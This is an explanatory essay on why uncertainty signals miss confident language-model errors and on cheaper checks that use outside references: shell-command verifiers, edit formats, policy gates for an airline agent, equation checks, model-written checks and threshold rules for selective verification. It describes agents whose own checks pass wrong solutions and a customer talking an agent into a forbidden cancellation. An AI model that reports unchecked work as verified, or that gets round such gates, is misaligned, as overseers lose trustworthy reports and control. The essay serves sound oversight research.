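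Most confident errors are thus likely to be uninformed guesses, for which *HACK* gives no comparable share. Whether the model has the correct answer stored matters mainly when an operator wants to correct an error. A better prompt may recover a stored answer, but a missing one has to come from another source. An uncertainty signal misses both kinds of error because the model is confident in both cases.

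### Errors that survive rephrasing

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts errors by whether asking in a different way corrects them. It uses "confabulation" for an error that remains however the question is asked. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for arbitrary errors, which are nearly the opposite, so the term can mislead their readers and "persistent error" is a safer name.

The researchers asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. An error is a "semantic illusion" if at least one variation yields the correct answer. If none does but at least one response expresses uncertainty, the error counts as expressed uncertainty. The remaining errors are persistent. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, first without and then with an extra instruction that invited "I don't know" as an answer. Miss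 rates are averages over seven uncertainty-based detectors.

| Kind of error | Share, no invitation | Missed | Share, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some variation corrects it | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Model expresses uncertainty | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

Without the invitation, the detectors missed persistent errors no more often than correctable ones. This is not clear evidence against the view that repeatable errors are harder to detect, because an error counts as persistent if the model is always wrong, even if its answers differ. For example, a model that names a different wrong city each time makes a persistent error with high entropy. A model that repeats one wrong answer in every sample may still get the question right once someone rewords it, so Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors can be either persistent or correctable.

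The invitation reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4% of the total, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. That half is an imprecise figure because the detectors differed widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. A user also might not see "I don't know" each time, because an error no longer counts as persistent if the model expresses doubt under any one of the tested variations.

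Rephrasing a question could serve as a signal, since a change of answer is a reason to check. On a typical correctable question, however, only 13% of the paraphrases led Llama to the right answer, and 17% did so for Gemma. If paraphrases behave independently, five of them would produce at least one correct answer from Llama about half the time, and ten would about three quarters of the time. The operator would see the disagreement but wouldn't know which answer was right. Ten paraphrases take as much computation as ten ordinary samples, and they can expose some errors that the model repeats when the wording stays the same.

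### Where confident errors come from

One source of confident, repeatable errors is false or skewed training data. A misconception that many people repeat appears in the data as often as many true statements, and the model may learn it just as firmly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. With five samples per question, the AUROC was only 0.58. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the answers hardly varied in either case. The questions were chosen to provoke this kind of error, so the result is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. Tan and colleagues also conjecture that misconceptions in the training data, along with biases from supervised training, cause such errors, but they say this needs controlled experiments.

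Training can also reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model trained on such a score gains by answering even when it has little idea. It gains most by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that, given what the model has learned, three candidate answers have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its chance, its expected score is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. If it always gives the first answer, its expected score is 0.40. Training that maximizes this score therefore pushes the model to always give the first answer. Semantic entropy then falls to zero, but the answer still has a 60% chance of being wrong.

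This calculation shows that an incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much that incentive affects real training. The large effect of inviting "I don't know" is at least consistent with models having learned to answer by default.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, can weaken the link between probability and accuracy. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors under the Child prompt had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. A probability threshold that worked on the base model would miss many more errors on the assistant.

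Instruction training changes the scale of a model's probabilities, and an operator can partly compensate by choosing a new threshold. *HACK* fits a threshold to each model and reports mixed results. On Natural Questions, the share of Mistral's errors above the threshold fell from 40% to 29% after instruction training when certainty was measured by token probability, but rose from 20% to 31% when it was measured by semantic entropy. Instruction training therefore doesn't always make errors harder to rank by certainty.

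Preference training, in which a model learns to favour the responses that people or other models prefer, may also make errors harder for readers to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had three language models rate whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with its explanation. They followed the open model Tulu3.1-8B through its training on school mathematics. Among wrong answers that the raters had accepted without an explanation, reading the explanation led them to reject 72% before preference training and 60% afterwards. The raters agreed only moderately with human judges, so the result may not hold for human readers. The experiment also measured how convincing the explanations were, not how certain the model was.

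### When different models make the same mistake

An operator who distrusts one model's confidence might ask another model and treat agreement as evidence that the answer is right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent models' answers are by comparing 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

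Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did models that were individually more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to choose them. Even so, an operator can't use the agreement any better to detect errors.

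More recent results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research for the typical human range of 0.1 to 0.3.

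An example with mostly invented figures shows how much this weakens agreement as evidence. The first model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The second model gives the same answer as the first on 680 of the 800 questions the first gets right, and is also wrong on 120 of the 200 the first gets wrong.

| How often they share a wrong answer when both are wrong | Shared wrong answers | Error rate when they agree |
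|---|---|---|
| 33% (random choice) | 40 | 6% |
| 60% (Kim and colleagues) | 72 | 10% |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 104 | 13% |

Agreement still lowers the error rate from the original 20%, but by much less than an operator would expect from two independent models.

Models seem to share fewer confident errors when they write their own answers. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error on a question, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. In *HACK*, the errors that pairs of models made despite both knowing the answer overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

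The contrast arises partly because the studies use different denominators. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model gets right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines how often models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer in one measure. It pairs every sampled answer from one model with every answer from the other, then divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer a question five times, and both give the correct answer twice and the same wrong answer three times. Of the 25 pairs, 9 share the wrong answer and 21 contain at least one wrong answer, so the measure is 0.43. Dividing by only the 9 pairs in which both answers are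 wrong would give 1.

### How common confident errors are

People who favour uncertainty signals can reply that confident errors are a minority, and the most direct count supports them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) drew ten answers per question from Llama3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. For about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten were identical. The share with the same meaning in all ten would be at least as large. Most errors on this task therefore showed some disagreement among the ten answers, though not necessarily enough to pass a useful threshold.

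The 12% can't be compared directly with the other shares. The 9% to 43% in *HACK* covers only errors on questions that the model can answer, and the 36% and 4% in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* cover errors that no phrasing corrects, whether or not the wrong answer stays the same. All of these figures come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters answering short factual questions, so an operator can't use them to predict the share for a frontier model or an agent. An agent may copy a wrong value from a tool with full confidence, so confident errors could make up a larger share of its errors than of those on a trivia test.

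Even a small share of confident errors matters more after filtering. For example, if a signal flags 80% of unstable errors and 5% of confident ones, confident errors rise from 12% of all errors to 39% of those it misses.

Internal probes are a more promising reply. The argument about settled falsehoods applies to output probabilities, and a model's activations contain more information than those. *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.58. In *HACK*, certainty-based methods did well on errors overall but much worse on certainty misalignment, while probes did almost equally well on both. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that, among uncertainty-based detectors, those that use internal states best detected persistent errors.

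Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They combined the score from a probe on the second model's activations with the score from the first model's probe. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879 when the second model had 70 billion parameters, and to 0.845 when it had 3 billion. The second model reads the answer once and generates nothing, so this takes less computation than repeated sampling with a model of the same size. Like other probes, the method needs open models and labelled examples, and here the examples have to include confident errors.

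Another approach changes the model itself. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trains a model to give more varied answers, in the hope that repeated samples will disagree when the model is uncertain. This could help where the model has other candidate answers that it rarely produces, but it seems less likely to help with a misconception that the model has learned firmly.

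To find out how much confident errors matter for a given system, an operator would run strong checks on a random sample of its outputs, flagged or not. For each wrong output, they would then sample more answers at the system's normal temperature, using both the original wording and paraphrases. This would show what share of the wrong answers recur every time with the original wording, and how many of those change when the question is rephrased. Comparing the signals on each group at the same false-alarm rate would show which errors each signal misses. With 200 errors, an estimated share of 12% would be uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way. Finding 200 errors takes about 1,000 strong checks if a fifth of the outputs are wrong, and about 10,000 if only 2% are.

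## The view that a cheap check must refer to something outside the model

Suppose a model confidently writes a shell command with an option that the program doesn't have, and repeats it in every sample. Uncertainty signals would miss the error, but code could catch it in milliseconds by checking whether the program's manual lists the option.

A deterministic check is code that always returns the same verdict for the same input. It compares the output with a rule, a record or a computation that the model did not produce. Because it doesn't use the model's probabilities, it can catch errors the model is confident about. People who hold this view think the difficulty is finding a reference that is independent of the model and covers the error in question, and that the resources needed to run a check are rarely the obstacle.

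### Shell commands

*Look Before You Leap* tests the idea on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from a human-curated collection. The rest contain errors of four kinds, with 1,986 commands for each kind. The benchmark's author made the errors by altering commands and confirmed them with separate tests.

The verifier runs three checks before a command takes effect. The shell's parser reads the command without executing it, a lookup checks whether the program is installed, and a third check compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If no options could be extracted, which happened for 9% of the programs, the third check lets the command through.

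| Error | What the check consults | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed syntax | The shell's parser | 100% |
| Program not installed | The installed programs | 100% |
| Nonexistent long option | Help text and manual | 91.6% |
| Nonexistent short option | Help text and manual | 91.6% |

Together the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, because its list of options was reconstructed from text written for human readers and misses some real options. The parser and the lookup raised none because they directly test the property that makes a command invalid. An operator can therefore block commands that fail the syntax or program check and only issue a warning for a suspicious option. Once the list exists, checking a command takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

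The 95.8% is an average over four equal-sized groups of synthetic errors, and a real agent's errors may be distributed differently. If half of an agent's wrong commands were valid commands that did the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong folder, the same checks would catch about 48%. Outside the benchmark, the author tested only 42 commands written by one of Anthropic's Claude models. All were valid, so they can't be used to estimate recall on real errors.

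Four fifths of the benchmark's commands are invalid, so the reported precision of 97.5% is also higher than it would be in use. If only 20 of 1,000 commands were invalid, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 19 true flags and 98 false alarms, a precision of 16%. The syntax and program checks alone would still have a precision of 100% on complete commands, although the program lookup can miss user-defined shortcuts.

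### Why edits by line number fail silently

Whether a cheap check is possible depends partly on how the model expresses its output. Coding agents often describe a change to a file and let another program apply it. Suppose an agent reads a file and writes "replace lines 40 to 52", but another edit has meanwhile inserted a line near the top. The text the agent meant to replace is now on lines 41 to 53. The program still replaces lines 40 to 52, so it deletes the line before the intended text and leaves the last line of that text in place. It reports no error, because the file has lines 40 to 52 and line numbers give the program nothing to compare with the text there.

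Those numbers were correct when the agent read the file, and it may have been certain of them, so no measure of its uncertainty could reveal the mistake.

A search-and-replace edit quotes the old text instead. If the text has changed, the program can't find it and reports a failure. The agent can then reread the file. *Look Before You Leap* compares these formats on 640 edits to 224 Python files. The benchmark sets the correct final file in advance, then shifts lines or changes indentation before applying the edit.

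| How the edit locates the text | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The remaining edits failed with an error message. Quoting the exact text is safe but often fails, and the agent must then try again. Approximate matching almost always succeeded on single edits, but its rate of silent errors rose to 39% when an edit changed several places at once, because each quoted passage was shorter and easier to confuse with another. Identifying a function by name was also risky, since a file can contain several functions with the same name. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of these edits altered the wrong function.

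A stricter program accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quotation and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits after the file had changed, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

### Policy rules and database records

An agent may be able to carry out a command or an edit that is forbidden. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this problem in *Reason Less, Verify More* using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as a written document and changes bookings through tools. The cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request for an existing booking, even if the policy forbids that cancellation. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, 78% of the failures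 ended with incorrect data in the database and no error from any tool.

Reddy and colleagues placed small programs called gates between the agent and the tools. A gate works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call that would change the database.
2. Before the call runs, the gate reads the tool's name, the arguments and the current record.
3. It evaluates a policy rule written in code. For a cancellation, the rule covers the fare, the timing, any insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.
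4. It either allows the call or blocks it and returns a reason, and the agent can then try something else.

In one task, a customer makes false claims to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while no configuration without gates did so more than once in 16. The gate checks the booking record, so its result doesn't depend on whether the customer has convinced the agent.

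Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% (74 to 105 of 250 attempts). With new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something. Success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the smaller gain on the other tasks could be due to chance.

On balance, the gates left 145 of the original 176 failures in place. One reason is that the 78% includes every wrong final database, and an agent can book the wrong flight without breaking any rule. Another is that a blocked agent doesn't always find a permitted solution. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

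Reddy and colleagues also audited the blocked calls, counting a block as right if the benchmark's reference solution avoids the same call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be permitted | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage change must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 9 | 100% |

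The baggage gate applies a written policy without using a model, yet 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. A deterministic check repeats any mistake in its code whenever the same case comes up, so an operator has to measure its precision, as with any other signal.

The second round used new seeds but the same tasks, so it doesn't test the gates on unfamiliar requests. Some of the benefit may come from the reason that a gate returns, not just from the block. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has replicated the result. Gates didn't help in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. An operator who can change a tool should probably build the rule into it.

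### Equations checked as the model writes them

A computation can serve as the reference where no record exists. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check the equations in a model's mathematical reasoning while the model is still writing. Their program extracts each completed equation, skips definitions such as x = θ/A, and computes both sides numerically, substituting sample values for any variables. For example, if a model writes (x + 1)² = x² + 1, the equation fails at x = 2 because the left side is 9 and the right side is 5.

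When a check fails, the program deletes whatever the model has written since the faulty step and adds a sentence that gives the values of the two sides and says they differ. The model continues from there. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the corrections lengthen answers by 6% to 7% on average.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem.

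| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among answers with a flagged equation and hardly changed among the others. The checks found a false equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. They can't detect a misread problem, an unsuitable method or a false premise followed by correct calculation. If a problem asks for an integral from 0 to 2 and the model computes it from 0 to 1, every equation may still be true.

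A false equation is also weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. Without interruptions, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but the program would have flagged at least 53% of all its answers. Even if the program had flagged 72% of the wrong answers, the highest figure for any model, those would be only 27% of all answers. The other flagged answers, at least 26% of the total, would be correct, so at most about 51% of flagged answers would be wrong. Correct answers can be flagged because a model may make a slip and correct it later, or because an equation holds only under assumptions stated in the problem, which the program doesn't read. A mistaken flag wastes little if the model is only asked to redo one line, but the flags would be a poor basis for rejecting answers or sending them to a human reviewer.

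### What the checks leave out

Each of these checks tests a property that someone chose in advance. *Look Before You Leap* explicitly does not address whether an action is the right one, and Reddy and colleagues restrict gates to rules that code can check from the current record and the proposed call. Those gates can't enforce a rule that depends on legal interpretation or on an ambiguous request.

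This limit already applies to the order for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado". The restaurant could check the order against the menu, the stock and the maximum quantity, but two bowls with avocado would pass all of these checks. The customer's sentence is the only record of what they wanted. Code can find the words "two" and "avocado" in it, but a general check has to work out what "only one" refers to, and the operator would normally use another language model for that. The sentence is outside the model that produced the order, but interpreting it would again depend on a model's judgment.

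People also have to write the rules, test them and keep them up to date. Checking a cancellation takes almost no computation, but the gate covers only one kind of request under one airline's policy. The total work therefore depends heavily on how many properties the operator needs to specify.

### Checks that a model writes

A language model can reduce that work by writing the checks. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) start with outputs labelled right or wrong. A model writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which accepts or rejects an output. The system repeatedly selects a promising set, shows the model examples that the set misjudged, and has the model revise it. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set whose results best match the labels. The final sets contain one to six functions.

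Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on outputs from GPT-4.1. They also applied the finished checks to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows the best result on GPT-4.1's outputs for each kind of task.

| Task | Model that wrote the checks | First version | After the search | On the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
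| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Function calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The scores after the search are probably too high, because they seem to come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, and the mathematics set contains only 60 problems. The last column is a better guide, but its scores vary widely. GPT-5.4's checks for function calls scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs but only 49.7 on Gemini's, no better than the first version of those checks.

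The published code also raises doubts about how independent the checks are. The best set for mathematics compares the model's answer with a field called "reference_answer", which another model fills in after reading the problem and the answer. A competition problem wouldn't state its solution, so that other model can either leave the field empty, which makes the code reject the answer, or enter its own solution. If it enters its own, the Python function would be comparing one model's answer with another's. Filling in the fields also requires a model call for each output, so the check takes far more computation than running a few lines of Python.

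One function in the programming set rejects code that contains words such as "probably" or "maybe". Such words may well correlate with errors, but they are an uncertainty signal taken from the text, and wrong code without them would pass. Another function uses an outside reference, the results of sample tests, but it accepts the code when no results are available. An operator who uses learned checks would therefore need to read each check's source code to see what information it uses.

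The checks can still be useful as feedback. When GPT-4.1 could call them as tools before answering, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on following instructions and from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls. On mathematics it rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a difference of four problems.

### When the same model writes the answer and the check

A check can consult a perfectly reliable reference and still miss an error if the model that made the error also generates the queries. *DVBench*, a benchmark by Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), provides an example from chip design. Engineers test a chip's design in simulation before it is manufactured. Their test program feeds inputs to the design, computes the expected outputs with a reference model (an ordinary program, not a language model) and reports any difference. In DVBench, an agent writes the whole test program from a specification. The agent can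 run its tests on a correct version of the design but can't read that version's code.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in the coding agent Codex, wrote test programs that compiled for all 95 tasks. On 90 tasks, the program accepted the correct design, meaning its predictions matched the design's outputs on the inputs the agent had chosen. Qian and colleagues then ran the agent's reference models on inputs they had prepared themselves. For 26 of the 90 tasks (29%), at least one prediction was wrong.

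This can happen because the agent chooses the inputs and writes the predictions from the same understanding of the specification. Suppose the specification requires special behaviour when a queue is full and a read and a write arrive together. An agent that overlooks this requirement will leave it out of the reference model and will probably not test it either. The predictions then match the design on every test the agent runs. The correct design is available as an outside reference, but the agent never runs it on the overlooked case.

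The standard is strict, since a single mismatch counts as a failure. Some mismatches concern technical details, such as a signal's value before the design has been reset. But the test programs also missed faults in the designs. Qian and colleagues planted ten faults in each design, one at a time. GPT-6 Astra's programs found 86% of them on average and found all ten on 53 of the 95 tasks. One program held each input steady for 64 clock cycles, so a faulty design that read the input one cycle late produced the same result as a correct one. On 35 tasks, the tests exercised at least 90% of the design by each of four measures, but on ten of these they missed at least one fault.

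Command-line agents often check their own work in a similar way. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models on 89 tasks. For each run, they used language models to find when the agent first had a complete solution and to classify the result of its next checks. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. The table gives results for three of the ten models and the average.

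| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Solutions that passed and were correct | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% |

The agents ran some check in more than 99% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, so a failed check is strong evidence of an error. A pass is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct, because nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed. For GPT-5.5, a pass raised the probability of a correct solution only from 49% to 64%.

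These checks did refer to something outside the model, because the agents ran programs, compiled files and inspected the results. In one task, an agent wrote a mathematical proof and submitted it to a proof checker, which rejected it and indicated the faulty line, and the agent then repaired the proof. That check covered the central requirement of the task. If an agent instead runs its program on one easy input, the output also comes from outside the model, but it is little evidence of how the program handles other inputs.

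GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own wrong solutions than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did. Its mistakes may be subtler on average, or a larger share may come from misreading the task, and the same misreading would then affect the check. Luo and colleagues' data don't separate these explanations.

If a different model writes the check from the specification, without seeing the answer, the check and the answer should share fewer mistakes. They will probably still share some, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong option. An operator can measure how much a check misses by planting known errors in correct outputs, as Qian and colleagues did, and counting how many the check catches. It is better if the person or model choosing those errors did not write the check, since whoever wrote it may overlook the same kinds of error again.

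## The view that a weak signal is enough to decide what to verify

Uncertainty signals miss confident errors, and a deterministic check covers only the properties that someone wrote into it. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that a signal too weak to judge an output may still show where a stronger check is worth running. Suppose outputs with one score are wrong 40% of the time and outputs with another are wrong 2% of the time. The score can't establish whether a particular output is wrong, but an operator should check the outputs in the 40% group first.

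A doctor who suspects tuberculosis faces a similar choice between treating the patient at once, withholding treatment, and ordering a test first. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer described this choice with two thresholds on the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests in between. Even an accurate test can be useless. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have the disease that, even after a negative result, the probability would be high enough for the doctor to treat.

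### Accept, reject or verify

In Kiyani and colleagues' framework, each output has a score W between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the output is more likely to be correct. The operator can accept the output, reject it, or verify it, which means running the strong check and following its result. Rejecting without a check makes sense when another attempt takes few resources, for example when the model can write a new answer.

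Alongside the false-acceptance rate, a share of the wrong outputs, there is a false-rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects without a strong check. The operator wants both rates to be low and also wants to run few checks, so the aim is to minimize

share verified + λ₁ × false-acceptance rate + λ₂ × false-rejection rate,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are penalties that the operator chooses.

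For example, suppose 25% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the penalties are 2 for a false acceptance and 3 for a false rejection. Each strong check adds 1/1,000 to the total. Accepting one of the 250 wrong outputs adds 2/250, as much as eight checks. Rejecting one of the 750 correct outputs adds 3/750, as much as four checks.

If the score is calibrated, outputs with score W are correct with probability W. The expected loss, measured in strong checks, is then 8(1 − W) for accepting an output, 4W for rejecting it, and 1 for verifying it.

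| Score W | Accept | Reject | Verify | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 | Verify |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1 | Verify |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1 | Accept |

Rejecting is better than verifying when 4W is less than 1, and accepting is better than verifying when 8(1 − W) is less than 1. The best rule is therefore to reject when W is below 0.25, accept when it is above 0.875, and verify in between. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, the rejection threshold is (1 − e)/λ₂ and the acceptance threshold is 1 − e/λ₁.

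Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated score, some rule with two thresholds is optimal. The region between the thresholds, where outputs are verified, can be empty. For example, verification is never worthwhile if a false acceptance and a false rejection are each less than twice as bad as having to do a check.

### Calibration and sharpness

The rule treats W as a probability, so W must be calibrated. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.95 are correct only 80% of the time. The operator expects an average loss of 0.4 from accepting each one, but the actual average is 1.6, so checking them would have led to a smaller loss. With enough labelled outputs, the operator can correct this by replacing each score with the fraction of labelled outputs with that score that were correct.

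Token probabilities in particular need this kind of correction because they partly reflect uncertainty about wording. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a separate controller that estimates the probability relevant to the decision, such as the chance that code will pass its tests. The controller would update this estimate using messages from models and tools, with measured outcomes used to set each message's weight. The paper argues for a design and doesn't test a finished system.

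A calibrated score can still be useless. In the example, a score of 0.75 for every output would be perfectly calibrated, because 75% of the outputs are correct. But every output would fall between the thresholds, and the operator would have to check them all. To save checks, the score also has to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. The following invented score is calibrated and much sharper.

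| Score | Outputs | Wrong | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 35 | Accept | 280 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 120 | Verify | 200 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 95 | Reject | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | | 500 |

This takes half the work of checking everything. A score of 0.40 is hardly better than a coin flip for judging a single output, but it can be used to direct the strong check to a group in which 60% of the outputs are wrong.

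### Confident errors fall in the accept region

If the score reflects the model's confidence, the 35 wrong outputs with a score of 0.95 are confident errors, and the operator accepts all of them. They are the only errors left, because the strong check catches those in the middle group and the operator discards the low-scoring outputs. Accepting them is the right decision under the cost formula, since checking all 700 high-scoring outputs would cost 700 to prevent damage of 280.

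The decision is no longer right if the operator could tell that confident errors are concentrated in one kind of request. Suppose 50 of the 700 outputs are orders with an exception, such as "only one with avocado", and 25 of those are wrong. The other 650 contain ten errors. The score is still calibrated overall, because 5% of the 700 are wrong. But checking only those 50 orders would cost 50 and prevent damage of 200. A rule that uses only the score can't separate these orders from the rest. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave rules that also use the request to future work.

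An operator who knew about the problem could set separate thresholds for orders with an exception. But the problem is hard to discover because outputs in the accept region don't get a strong check.

### How SSV learns the thresholds

Operators usually don't know whether a score is calibrated, and the mix of requests can change. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), therefore doesn't assume calibration. The operator sets a target for each error rate, such as accepting at most 15% of wrong outputs, and chooses two starting thresholds. SSV then handles each output as follows:

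1. It compares the score with the two thresholds.
2. If the score lies between them, it runs the strong check and follows the result.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, it usually accepts the output, but with a small probability q it runs the strong check anyway. Below the lower threshold, it usually rejects the output, again with occasional random checks.
4. After each strong check, it adjusts the thresholds.

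Only wrong outputs move the upper threshold. Let α be the target for false acceptance, η the step size, and q the probability that SSV runs the check in the region where the output scored. Between the thresholds, q is 1. If a wrong output scores above the upper threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q. If it scores lower, the threshold falls by ηα/q. Correct outputs move the lower threshold in the corresponding way.

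With a target of 0.15, a step size of 0.01 and random checks on 10% of accepted outputs, a wrong output above the upper threshold raises that threshold by 0.085 if a random check finds the error. A wrong output in the middle region lowers the threshold by 0.0015. If 15 of every 100 wrong outputs score above the threshold and the other 85 fall in the middle region, random checks find 1.5 of the 15 on average. Those 1.5 raise the threshold by about 0.13 in total, and the other 85 lower it by the same amount. The threshold therefore stops drifting once 15% of wrong outputs score above it.

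Without the random checks, SSV could accept nearly everything and never observe a mistake. If a model started repeating a new error with high confidence, the score would stay high and nothing would prompt a correction. Random checks find some of these errors however confident the model is, and the threshold then rises.

### What SSV guarantees

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-acceptance rate after N wrong outputs is at most α + Δ, where

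Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

and q is the smallest probability of a random check. The same bound holds for false rejections, with N counting correct outputs. The proof makes no assumption about the requests, the model or the quality of the score.

The margin Δ is large at first. With random checks on 10% of outputs, a step size of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.35 after 1,000 wrong outputs, 0.10 after 10,000 and 0.03 after 100,000. For a target of 15%, the bound after 1,000 wrong outputs only guarantees a rate below about 50%. If a quarter of all outputs are wrong, it takes 4,000 outputs to get there. The bound covers the worst case, and actual rates can be much closer to the target. More frequent random checks shrink the margin but use more of the resources that SSV is meant to save.

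The guarantee doesn't limit how many strong checks SSV runs. Suppose the score has no relation to correctness and both targets are 15%. The thresholds would settle where 15% of wrong outputs, and therefore 15% of all outputs, score above the upper one. Another 15% would score below the lower one, and SSV would check the remaining 70%. It would meet both targets, but the operator could do as well by randomly accepting 15% of outputs, rejecting another 15% and checking the rest. Meeting the targets is therefore no evidence that a signal is useful unless SSV meets them with fewer checks than random selection would need.

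The guarantee is also an average over all outputs. With 250 wrong outputs and a 15% target, SSV may accept 37 of them, and all 37 could be orders with an exception.

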